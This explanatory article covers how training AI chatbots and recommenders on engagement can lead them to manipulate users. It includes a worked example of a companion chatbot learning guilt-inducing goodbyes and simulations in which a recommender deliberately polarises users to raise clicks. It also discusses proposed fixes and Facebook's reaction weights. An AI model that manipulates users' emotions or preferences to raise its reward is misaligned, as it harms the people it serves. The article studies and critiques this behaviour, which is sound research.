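# Training AI on user engagement and the risk that it learns to manipulate emotions

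## What it means to reward an AI for engagement

Engagement is how much people use a product, measured by clicks, messages sent, minutes spent and days on which they return. The companies behind social media feeds, chatbots and some health apps collect these figures, and many use them to decide how their software behaves. Some train an AI system directly on the figures, while others build several versions and keep the one that people use most. Either way, a system can score well by being useful or good company, or by making people feel guilty or lonely when they try to leave, and the figures look the same in both cases. Researchers have written about the second possibility since at least 2017, at first for social media and later for chatbots that people treat as friends.

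### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and reward. At each step, the system receives a description of its situation, the *state*, and picks an *action*. It then receives a number, the *reward*, and the situation changes, partly because of the action. The system's rule for picking actions is its *policy*. Training adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely in similar states. Nobody labels the right action in advance, so the system has to try different actions, and it cannot learn to repeat one it has never taken.

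In a chatbot, the state might be the conversation so far, the action the next reply, and the reward the number of messages the user then sends. *Unknowable Manipulators* (Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter, 2017) describes a social network's feed in the same terms. The action is choosing which post to show, and the state combines what is on the screen with an estimate of the user's state of mind.

Actions have consequences beyond the next moment, so the usual goal is a total over several steps. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

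$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $R$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and arriving in state $s_{t+1}$, and $H$ is the *horizon*, the number of steps whose rewards count. A system with $H = 1$ is *myopic*: only the next reward matters. Many systems have no sharp cut-off and simply give later rewards less weight.

The state includes the user. If a reply leaves someone sadder or more attached to the chatbot, that changes $s_{t+1}$, and the change affects the total reward only through the rewards that follow.

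### What engagement metrics measure, and why companies use them

A company usually cares about outcomes that take longer to measure than clicks, such as advertising revenue or whether customers will still be around next year. Those outcomes don't help it decide which post to show one person at one moment. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that engagement is useful for this decision because feedback arrives for every post in the feed. Companies therefore use engagement as a proxy, measuring and optimising it in place of what they want, because an engaged user is more likely to come back and bring in ad revenue.

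The data also cost almost nothing, since users produce them by using the product, whereas a survey reaches only a small fraction of users. And the link to the business is real. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, drew on a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Several platforms had kept groups of users on roughly chronological feeds, and those users spent substantially less time and had lower retention than users whose feeds ranked posts by predicted engagement. The gap lasted for months or years. (Retention here means the share of users who are still using a product a given number of days after they started. Cunningham and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any measure of people choosing to open the app.)

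*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tuned the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta measured engagement over a week in two ways. *Breadth* is the share of periods in which a user engaged at all, averaged over users. *Depth* is the total amount of engagement among those who engaged at least once. Meta tested each new model in a seven-day A/B test, a live experiment in which randomly chosen groups get different versions. Seven of the eight models it deployed after launch raised engagement, the best of them by 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

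Meta trained its system to be engaging, but the main reward came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were, rather than directly from the number of messages users sent. Meta also built models to predict what real users would do, including whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes, but in the end used these predictions only to help select training examples. Nie and colleagues call the use of such signals in RL an open research question.

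Neither breadth nor depth measures how the user felt. A user who stays another half hour because the character is funny adds as much to depth as one who stays because the character sounds hurt. Platforms have known for years that people don't always approve of what they use. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 post by Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, who wrote that people engage more with content as it approaches the limit of what the rules allow, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it.

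*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) compares what language models change when asked to write a more engaging answer with what real users engage with. The models add claims, evidence and step-by-step justification. Real engagement is associated with emotional and expressive writing, and has a weak negative association with explicit reasoning. These are correlations across written answers, and no model was trained on engagement. Still, they suggest that training on real users' behaviour could teach a model to write more emotionally than it does when only asked to be engaging.

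### A goodbye, worked through

Suppose a user tells a companion chatbot (one presented as a friend, partner or character and used mainly for company) that they are going to bed. The chatbot can wish them good night, or it can say that it will be lonely and ask why they always leave so soon. Its reward is the number of further messages the user sends, which averages 0.2 after the plain farewell and 1.4 after the guilt-inducing one. These figures are invented and do not come from researchers' audits of farewells in real companion apps.

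Let $p$ be the probability that the policy picks the guilt-inducing reply. The expected reward per goodbye is

$$0.2(1-p) + 1.4p = 0.2 + 1.2p$$

This increases with $p$ up to $p = 1$, so the best policy under this reward is to send the guilt-inducing reply every time.

Suppose the chatbot starts out sending the guilt-inducing reply 5% of the time, perhaps because similar messages sometimes appear in the text it learned from. The average reward is then 0.26. Many RL methods compare each reply's reward with the average. The guilt-inducing reply beats it by 1.14 and the plain farewell falls short by 0.06, so each round of training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. As $p$ grows, the average rises and the plain farewell falls further below it. In 1,000 goodbyes, the initial policy collects about 260 messages, and the policy that training approaches collects 1,400.

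The calculation is the same whether the guilt-inducing reply makes users miserable or charms them, because it doesn't include their welfare. The 1.4 is an average that may well include both kinds of user. Message counts alone can't supply a penalty for harm, so somebody would have to measure the harm separately and subtract it from the reward. Training would favour the plain farewell only if that penalty exceeded 1.2 messages per goodbye.

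### Exploiting a user and changing a user

The problem may correct itself if people who feel bad stop coming back, but that depends on how long a period the reward covers and on how the replies affect people.

The chatbot in the example is myopic, meaning that it optimizes only for the messages that follow this goodbye. It gets more of them by exploiting many users' existing reluctance to hurt anyone's feelings, and it has nothing to gain from making users more reluctant.

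Extend the horizon to include the next day. Say that a user who returns sends ten messages, and that 80% return after a plain farewell. The plain farewell is now worth 0.2 + 8 = 8.2. If the guilt-inducing reply annoys people, so that only 60% return, it is worth 1.4 + 6 = 7.4 and training drops it. But suppose that it gradually teaches people to feel responsible for the chatbot, and 90% return. Then it is worth 1.4 + 9 = 10.4, and its lead has grown from 1.2 messages to 2.2. The extra lead comes from having changed the user. (The break-even point is a return rate of 68%.)

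*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal account of incentives to influence people and finds that a longer horizon, meaning that the system counts rewards further into the future, can strengthen or weaken them. A longer horizon gives slow influence time to work and allows kinds of influence that need many steps, but it also counts delayed losses. The paper gives clickbait as an example of a tactic that works only over short horizons, because it gets clicks now but erodes trust later. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. The paper concludes that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

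Companies are nevertheless optimizing for engagement over longer periods. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has deployed rewards for deeper sessions and for users taking up uses of the site beyond their established interests. A/B tests showed gains in engagement and retention. The second reward in effect rewards the system for changing the user, though the change is mild and many people would welcome it.

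A system trained to be myopic, meaning to pursue only immediate reward, can still learn to pursue later benefits if another part of its training rewards them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks. It can improve by predicting better or by making its audience easier to predict. Myopic training can hide the second option because the later benefit doesn't count towards the system's reward. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained several recommenders side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best, based on performance over the whole interval. In their simulation, where recommendations shift people's interests by design, the outer loop made those interests drift earlier, faster and further.

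Meta's procedure has a similar structure. Its RL stage optimises one reply at a time, and Meta then tests each new model on a week of user engagement. Eight launches select far more weakly than Krueger and colleagues' experiment did, and the structure by itself is not evidence that anyone's feelings or habits changed. It does mean that "we only train on the next reply" would be an incomplete answer to someone worried about longer-term effects.

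A myopic system can also change people without gaining from it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated both kinds of recommender. The RL system drove users' preferences towards one spot, and the myopic one did the same to a lesser degree. The two risks differ in whether the change earns reward. Ordinary engagement metrics don show whether a change has happened, because a system that completely overwrote someone's preferences would still count as performing well as long as that person stayed engaged.

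Both risks appear in the early warnings. Albanie and colleagues imagined a feed that sells energy drinks. It might show the advertisement when a student is up late before an exam, and over a longer period it might learn to disturb the student's sleep because that sells more. In another example, a feed encourages a group of friends to talk in a way that leaves one of them out, because lonely people respond better to advertisements for dating sites. They argued that this could happen without the network's operator intending it or being able to see it in the model, but they had no case of it happening.

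In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people fix an objective and the machine pursues it, because people can seldom write down everything they care about. His clearest example is social media. He writes that algorithms that maximise clicks will learn to manipulate people so that their clicking becomes more predictable, and that this may be feeding political extremism.

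Rewarding engagement gives a system an incentive to change its users, but that does not mean it will. The system must optimize over a long enough period for the change in the user to increase engagement, and it must be capable enough to find the strategy. A feed full of inflammatory posts does not prove that this happened, because such posts also get immediate clicks, and a system that ignores long-term effects would choose them too. In 2022, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues noted that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

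### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, even between people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the proposals along four dimensions. A system has an *incentive* to influence a person if doing so would raise its reward in training. It has *intent* if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. *Covertness* is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to influence them. *Harm*, on one account the paper reviews, means that the person would have been better off without the action.

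Definitions of manipulation differ in what they require. For Susser and colleagues, the manipulator must deliberately and secretly exploit a weakness in someone's decision-making. Baron requires only that the manipulator intend to reach some goal and be reckless about the means. Kenton and colleagues, writing about language-based AI, do not require intent. They look at whether the person's response benefits the system, whether the influence bypassed rational deliberation, and whether it had repercussions. They admit that their definition may also cover a story that plays on its readers' emotions.

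Albanie and colleagues define manipulation most broadly, as any deliberate influence on behaviour that serves an objective. By this definition, a bar owner who asks customers to buy another drink is manipulating them in the first degree. Handing out free, heavily salted snacks is third-degree manipulation, where the influence is indirect and most customers cannot see how it works. Most people would call only the snacks manipulation, and the difference is that their influence is covert.

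Each dimension is hard to use in a definition of manipulation. A definition that ignores intent would include a guilt-inducing reply that a system tried once at random, but researchers have not agreed on a test for intent. A definition that does not require harm would include a maths tutor that reorders exercises to change what a pupil believes, but showing harm means judging how the person would have fared otherwise. Covertness is a matter of degree. The user in the goodbye example can read the whole reply, but probably does not know that training selected its words because they keep people typing.

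Here, manipulation means influence that a system has an incentive to exert, that is hidden from the person or bypasses their judgement, and that may harm them. The definition leaves out intent, mainly because outsiders can rarely test for it.

A system can meet this definition without wanting anything. In the goodbye example, the incentive is the gap of 1.2 messages, which is a fact about the users and the reward. Because of that gap, training makes one reply more probable, and this doesn't require the chatbot to desire company or understand guilt. Even the definitions that require intent can apply to such a system, because Carroll and colleagues describe intent by how a system works and explicitly make no claim about minds. One proposal they discuss is to check whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. For example, if the chatbot would switch to plain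 farewells if guilt drove users away, that would count towards intent. They add that the designers remain responsible whatever the test shows.

However, a chatbot rewarded for engagement may have learned manipulative behaviour from another source. Language models learn from novels and internet text in which people manipulate one another, and they can reproduce this behaviour without any reward for engagement. A chatbot that makes users feel guilty for saying goodbye may have learned to do so from its users' reactions, from a writer's instructions or from fiction. To identify the source, researchers need to compare systems trained with and without the reward, or at least have a record of how the behaviour changed during training.

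## A simulated recommender that learned to polarise its users

Researchers can make that kind of comparison in a simulation, because they write the rules for how users behave and can read users' opinions directly. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, built a small simulation to test Russell's worry that a recommender trained to maximise clicks will learn to change its users. Their agent learned to show left-wing users right-wing articles, which in this simulation made them more left-wing, and then switch to the left-wing articles they had become more likely to click on. They call this *user tampering*, which means changing someone's preferences or opinions because the changed person yields more reward.

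### From recommendation to opinion to click

Kasirzadeh and Evans first write the recommendation problem as a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical form of an RL problem. It consists of states, actions, rewards, a function $T(s, a, s')$ that gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that sets how much later rewards count. Here an action is the choice of an article, the reward is a click or a like, and the state is a record of how the user responded to recent recommendations.

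That record leaves out the user's interests and opinions. Suppose that two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, whereas Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender is in the same state with both of them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Because the recommender cannot observe users' interests and opinions, the paper adds these to the model as a hidden variable, $\theta$.

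The next step is to draw a *causal influence diagram*, a graph with nodes for the agent's decisions, its rewards and other relevant variables, and arrows from causes to effects. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how to use such a graph to identify which variables an agent can have an incentive to control. An agent can have an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that variable, to a reward.

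One such chain is what the designers want: recommendation $A_t$ affects the next state $S_{t+1}$, which records whether the user clicked, and this determines the reward $R_t$. But there is also a chain through the user's opinions:

$$A_t \to \theta_{t+1} \to S_{t+2} \to R_{t+1}$$

The recommendation changes what the user thinks, which changes whether they click next time. This causal chain exists in any recommender whose state records clicks, as long as what people read affects what they think. Removing clicks from the state would break the chain, but the agent could then no longer connect its recommendations with their results, and making that connection is the point of using RL.

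A chain of arrows shows only that an incentive is possible. There must also be some change in opinion that the agent can cause and that would raise its reward, in which case the agent has an *instrumental goal*. The paper then gives two definitions, which separate what an agent could learn from what it has learned:

- User tampering is *learnable* if the agent has an instrumental goal to affect $\theta$ at some time step.
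- An agent *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one state, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations have no effect on opinions.

Neither definition requires harm. A recommender would also be exploiting user tampering if it showed someone beginners' chess videos because this would lead them to love chess and watch more chess videos.

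### The simulation

The simulated recommender picks 30 articles in a row for one user, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Every click earns a reward of 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.999, so the last click counts for nearly as much as the first. The agent sees only six numbers, namely how many articles it has shown from each source and how many of those the user clicked on. The hidden variable $\theta$ consists of the user's probabilities of clicking on an article from each source. Each training episode starts with one of five users, picked at random:

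| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Opinions change by a single rule. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies their probability of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1. Right-wing users react to left-wing articles in the same way, and centrists never change. The simulation caps the probability at 0.75 so that no user clicks on everything from their own side. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the rule loosely on research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

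The paper does not give the size of the factor, but even a small one lets the agent get more clicks by polarising users. Suppose the factor is always 1.1. Showing the strong left user 30 left-wing articles gets 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. If the agent instead starts with seven right-wing articles, those get only 0.7 clicks, but the user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles rises to 0.4 × 1.1⁷ ≈ 0.78, capped at 0.75. The other 23 articles then get 17.25 clicks, for a total of about 18. A myopic agent would not do this, because it immediately loses 0.3 clicks with each right-wing article. An agent that counts all 30 rewards gains from showing a single right-wing article at the start if the factor is above about 1.026.

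The agent learned by *Q-learning*, which estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each state. Commercial recommenders tend to use a "deep" version, in which a neural network makes the estimates. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the simple version because it provably converges towards the best policy, whereas a deep one might have settled on a harmless policy even if tampering earned more reward.

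After training, the researchers ran the learned policy for 10,000 episodes with each user. With left-wing users, the agent spent roughly the first quarter of an episode on left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed what kind of user it had. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, although these users were unlikely to click on them. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing articles and got the clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The same three phases appeared with four users who had not been part of the training, including one who clicked on half of all left-wing articles and hardly any others.

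The exception was the centrist, whose opinions the agent couldn't change. It recommended what this user already liked, which is good evidence that it was exploiting the polarisation rule rather than just showing everybody a phase of unpopular articles.

For comparison, the researchers also wrote a simple recommender that picks at random for the first third of the episode and then sticks to whichever source has the best click rate. It earned about as much as the trained agent. They conclude that safer policies with similar rewards were available, but that training still produced the tampering policy every time they repeated it. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the ten random picks include about three articles from the opposing side, so the simple recommender also polarises its users, though by accident. A better benchmark would be the best policy a recommender could learn if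 opinions were fixed, which the paper's second definition uses.

### An effect written in by hand

Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarisation rule themselves, so their simulation can't show that recommendations polarise real people. They acknowledge that the rule is greatly simplified. They tested whether an agent would find and use such an effect if one existed, and theirs did, without being told that users had opinions.

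That is a fair reply, but a lot depends on the "if". The simulated effect never wears off, and users can't resist it or leave, however much they dislike what they see. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to stop their preferences from changing too much, and such people would presumably be harder to exploit. The learning problem was also very easy, with three actions and 30 steps. A commercial recommender may choose among millions of items, and it has to learn from people who differ in far more than their politics.

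*Studying the societal impact of recommender systems using simulation*, a critique from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), warns that papers in this field define polarisation in subtly different ways and that their results may differ vastly because of it.

Some researchers now simulate users with language models, which reduces the need for hand-written rules. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026), recommendations raised a polarisation score by 0.05 to 0.12 compared with a network in which users interacted only with their neighbours. The differences shrank when users in both conditions saw the same number of posts, so part of the effect came from seeing more posts. It is unclear how closely a language model's changes of opinion resemble a person's.

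### Hiding the incentive or cutting it

Researchers had already proposed fixes for agents that tamper with their own reward function, but Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that the user is part of the environment, not the reward function. Tampering with the user changes how the environment responds, while the reward function still counts clicks correctly. Most of the fixes assume that the hidden quantity at risk has no effect on the next state, whereas a user's opinions clearly affect what they click on. One fix that could carry over is to build a model of the user's preferences and reward the agent for the clicks that the model predicts. But the model would go out of date, and someone who became interested in politics for their own reasons would still see very little of it. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest confining RL to the parts of a recommender that serve other interests, such as those of content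 creators, but they don't test this.

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive. They introduced the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs, such as the drift in users' interests in their simulated recommender. Such a shift can be good, as when a working collision alarm reduces the number of collisions. They call an incentive for such a shift *present* if the shift would improve the system's performance, and *hidden* if the system behaves as though the incentive weren't there.

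A very simple game tested whether myopic training hides incentives of this kind, as it should. At each step an agent cooperates or defects. Cooperating reduces its current reward by half a point and adds a full point to its next one, so a myopic agent, which considers only the current reward, should always defect. Ordinary training produced agents that defected, but adding the outer loop that copies the best performers often produced cooperation instead. A myopic version of Q-learning also produced cooperation without any outer loop. In three runs out of five, the agent went on cooperating 80–90% of the time. Setting the horizon to one step therefore does not guarantee a myopic system. Q-learning failed because the agent usually repeated its previous action, so cooperation tended to happen just after earlier cooperation had raised the reward, and the algorithm credited the current action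 instead of the earlier one.

Their remedy, *context swapping*, trains several agents in parallel and keeps moving them between copies of the environment, so that if an agent changes its users, the benefit goes to whichever agent comes next. This mostly worked in the test games but failed in their simulated recommender. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) used the same simulation and helps explain why. Swapping slowed learning at first, which kept the drift in users' interests small. Later it made the recommender more accurate, and the drift grew, because an accurate recommender keeps showing users the same topics and users in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see.

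Farquhar and colleagues propose cutting the chain in the diagram. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Political beliefs are an example. Their *path-specific objective* rewards an agent only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part. Training calculates each reward as if the delicate part had followed a default course, such as staying as it is now.

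They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and an ordinary agent would push them into the river. With the path-specific objective, the calculation assumes that the person stays on the path whatever the agent does, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, however, the agent takes the short way. This partly addresses the worry about outdated preference models, since the agent can respond to changes it had no incentive to cause. In the polarisation simulation, the calculation would hold the strong left user's click probability at 0.4 however many right-wing articles the agent showed, so showing them would be a pure loss.

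In the recommender simulation, the path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' interests without much loss of accuracy, and it added less than 15% to training time. Interests still drifted, as they did even when recommendations were completely random. Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the system's unintended effects are harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call *stability* and regard as hard to prove. If the content that someone already finds most interesting also happens to radicalise them, a recommender with no incentive to radicalise anyone will still show it to them. Experiments alone also can't identify path-specific effects over more than one step, so designers would need a simulation or further assumptions to work out how a person's opinions would have developed.

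### Penalising the change itself

In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues penalise unwanted changes in preference whether or not the system has an incentive to cause them. They first train a neural network to infer a user's preferences, and how these change, from records of what users saw and chose. They can then simulate how a new recommender would affect people before anyone deploys it.

To decide which changes are unwanted, they compare the resulting preferences with two others that they consider fairly safe: the ones the user started with, and the ones the user would have developed with random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. The penalised system's reward is the sum of three scores, which measure how well the chosen items suit the user's current preferences, their initial preferences and their random-feed preferences. These are the average totals for four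 recommenders in the simulation:

| Items judged by | Myopic | RL | Myopic, penalised | RL, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Random-feed preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The ordinary RL recommender got the most engagement, but with items that were worth nothing by the users' original preferences. The penalty fixed this but cut engagement by 30%, to below that of the ordinary myopic recommender. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but a company that launches new models for gains of a few per cent probably wouldn't. Protecting users doesn't always reduce engagement. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, published by Facebook, reports that reducing exposure to potentially objectionable content on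 a live video recommender raised engagement by up to 2%.

The figures in the table assume exact knowledge of how the simulated users work. When the researchers trained on their learned model of the users instead, the penalised RL system had a true total of 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. The learned model overestimated the total for the unpenalised, manipulative system at 7.17, about twice its true value, but still ranked the two systems correctly.

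Carroll and colleagues also built the effect into their simulation. They made users more predictable when they held certain preferences, and chose the set-up so that an RL system would act on the incentive. I would worry more about using the random feed as a standard, because random recommendations influence people too. In the polarisation simulation, a random recommender would show a left-wing user about ten right-wing articles out of 30, and seven are enough to reach the cap with a factor of 1.1. A fully polarised user would then count as the natural outcome under the random-feed score, and only the comparison with initial preferences would penalise that outcome.

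### Which preferences should count

Initial preferences are not a reliable standard either, since people change their minds for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues (2024) look for a better one. They replace the single reward function with a family $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the person's current state of mind, and let the AI's actions change $\theta$. The same person can then score the same action differently at different times.

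In one example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He would score this at −100 as he is now, but at +100 once he had become a conspiracy theorist. Clicks measure what a person wants at the moment of clicking, so a recommender trained on them in effect scores each step by Bob's state of mind at the time. If it converts him, it receives −100 once and +100 at every later step. Over $H$ steps the total is

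$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

which beats leaving him alone whenever $H$ is greater than 2.

The paper compares eight objectives and finds faults in all of them. Judging everything by Bob's final preferences lets the system influence him even more freely, because his original objections no longer count. Judging by his initial preferences protects him if he starts out sceptical, but if he starts out as a believer, the system will try to keep him one. This objective can also make people miserable. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system optimising for that ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

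Other objectives use the preferences that a person would have developed without the AI, or forbid the AI from changing those preferences. These objectives prevent the AI from helping people change for the better, which is the purpose of a tutor or a therapist. Counting only the next reward still permits clickbait, and treating one set of preferences as correct requires somebody to choose that set. The most cautious objective, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, allows only policies that every possible version of the person would rate at least as highly as inaction, which in Bob's case leaves only inaction.

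These counterexamples cover eight particular objectives and don't prove that a ninth would fail. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI systems can make acceptable trade-offs, as people do when they help one another without a theory of whose preferences count. The question was still open in 2026. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on the same framework, the field lacks a paradigm for how people's judgements should develop as they interact with a system that adapts to them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites a proposal by Kanwal and Tran to treat regulating AI's influence on preferences as the central problem of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want.

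### Tests on real users

Recent studies of real people test parts of the chain from recommendation to opinion to click. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, showed people more partisan recommendations on an imitation of YouTube and detected no polarising effect on their opinions. Their four experiments, with nearly 9,000 participants, are strong evidence against a large, quick effect. A slow one could still exist, since participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The experiments also didn't include an agent searching for whatever would move each person. A field experiment on X did shift people's feelings towards the other party, by about two degrees on a "feeling thermometer", according to an expert comment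 published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025).

*Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) analysed viewing data donated by TikTok users and found that their interests never converged, unlike those of the simulated users, which RL drove towards one spot. Perhaps TikTok's recommender has no such effect, or perhaps real people get bored. Viewing data alone can't show which explanation is right, because there is no record of what the same people would have watched with a different recommender.

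The second link is just as hard to isolate. YouTube's engineers reported that one change to an RL recommender raised watch time by 0.85%, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the engineers did not establish whether influencing users over time contributed to their results.

A lasting change in someone's feed may not mean that the person has changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how a temporary intervention can alter feeds in the long run. If a recommender has underestimated someone's interest in a topic, it rarely shows them that topic and so gets little data to correct its estimate. An intervention that shows them more of it provides that data. In a platform's logs, an existing interest that the recommender has just detected could look much like one it has created. To tell them apart, researchers would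 need to randomly assign people to an RL recommender or a myopic one for months, and measure their opinions separately from their clicks.

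## Social media feeds ranked by predicted engagement

Most social media feeds are simpler than the recommenders in those simulations. A model predicts how likely a person is to click on, comment on or share each post, and the platform puts the posts with the highest predicted engagement at the top. Engineers train the model by *supervised learning* on records of what people saw and what they did next. These records already contain the right answers, so the model doesn't have to learn by trial and error. Platforms that use RL tend to use it for particular decisions.

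### From predictions to a ranking

The platform combines the predictions into one score for each post:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k \, p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability that this user will take action $k$ on this post, and $w_k$ is the weight the company gives to that action. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes Twitter's version from April 2023, which used ten kinds of engagement, including replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

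Suppose Facebook has to order two posts for the same user, a friend's holiday photo and an angry post about a local politician. A like counts 1 point and a substantial comment 30, as in a formula Facebook adopted in 2018. The probabilities below are invented.

| | Like | Emoji reaction | Comment | Score if a reaction counts 1 | Score if a reaction counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
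| Angry post | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.70 |

The angry post ranks above the photo once a reaction counts more than 2.5 times as much as a like. Only the weight differs between the two columns. In the ranking code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like, while a predicted report to the moderators had a large negative weight.

The score predicts one person's response to one post, so training a model to make that prediction doesn't reward user tampering. But the caveat about Meta's AI characters also applies here, because platforms choose models and weights partly by A/B tests that measure longer-term use.

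### Where platforms use reinforcement learning

YouTube is the best-known case. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes a YouTube RL system that picks from millions of videos and learns from logs of what earlier versions recommended. Its reward includes what the user goes on to watch as well as the next click. The 0.85% gain in watch time mentioned above came from adjusting the training to account for YouTube showing several recommendations at once.

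Facebook has used reinforcement learning to decide whether to send people notifications. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes the system, which chooses between sending a notification and dropping it. It receives a reward when the person is active on Facebook and a small penalty for each notification it sends. Because it estimates the long-term value of both actions, it can learn not to notify someone who would have opened the app anyway. It replaced a supervised system for some types of notification, and Facebook reported significant gains in activity.

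The Chinese short-video app Kuaishou went further and trained its recommender to increase retention. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe a reward that is higher when users return to the app sooner. They report consistent gains in retention and daily users. Like other engagement figures, these gains don't show whether people were glad of what they watched.

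### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In late 2017, people were liking, commenting on and resharing Facebook posts less than before. Rachel Metz, who reviewed internal documents for CNN Business, reports that Facebook drew up a plan that December to rank its feed by a new metric called *meaningful social interactions*, or MSI. When Zuckerberg announced the change in January 2018, he said it would be good for users' wellbeing and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. In their Wall Street Journal investigation, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found a less public motive in the company's memos: the fear that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether.

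Facebook's metric gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment or message. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), in the Washington Post, reported that since 2017 Facebook had given "angry" the same weight as "love", "haha", "wow" and "sad", five times that of a like. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes an extra step and so shows that a post made a greater emotional impression. The company was therefore deliberately optimising partly for emotional impact.

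The change worked by Facebook's own measures. In tests in August 2018, time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

Facebook's data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was making angry voices louder, and that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were far too common among reshared posts. Merrill and Oremus add that the data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts that attracted the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news.

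Some of the anger came from people who had adapted to the new formula. Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content because such content did better. The social media team of one Polish political party estimated that it had raised the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%, and said it did so because of the change. Facebook's researchers heard that Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

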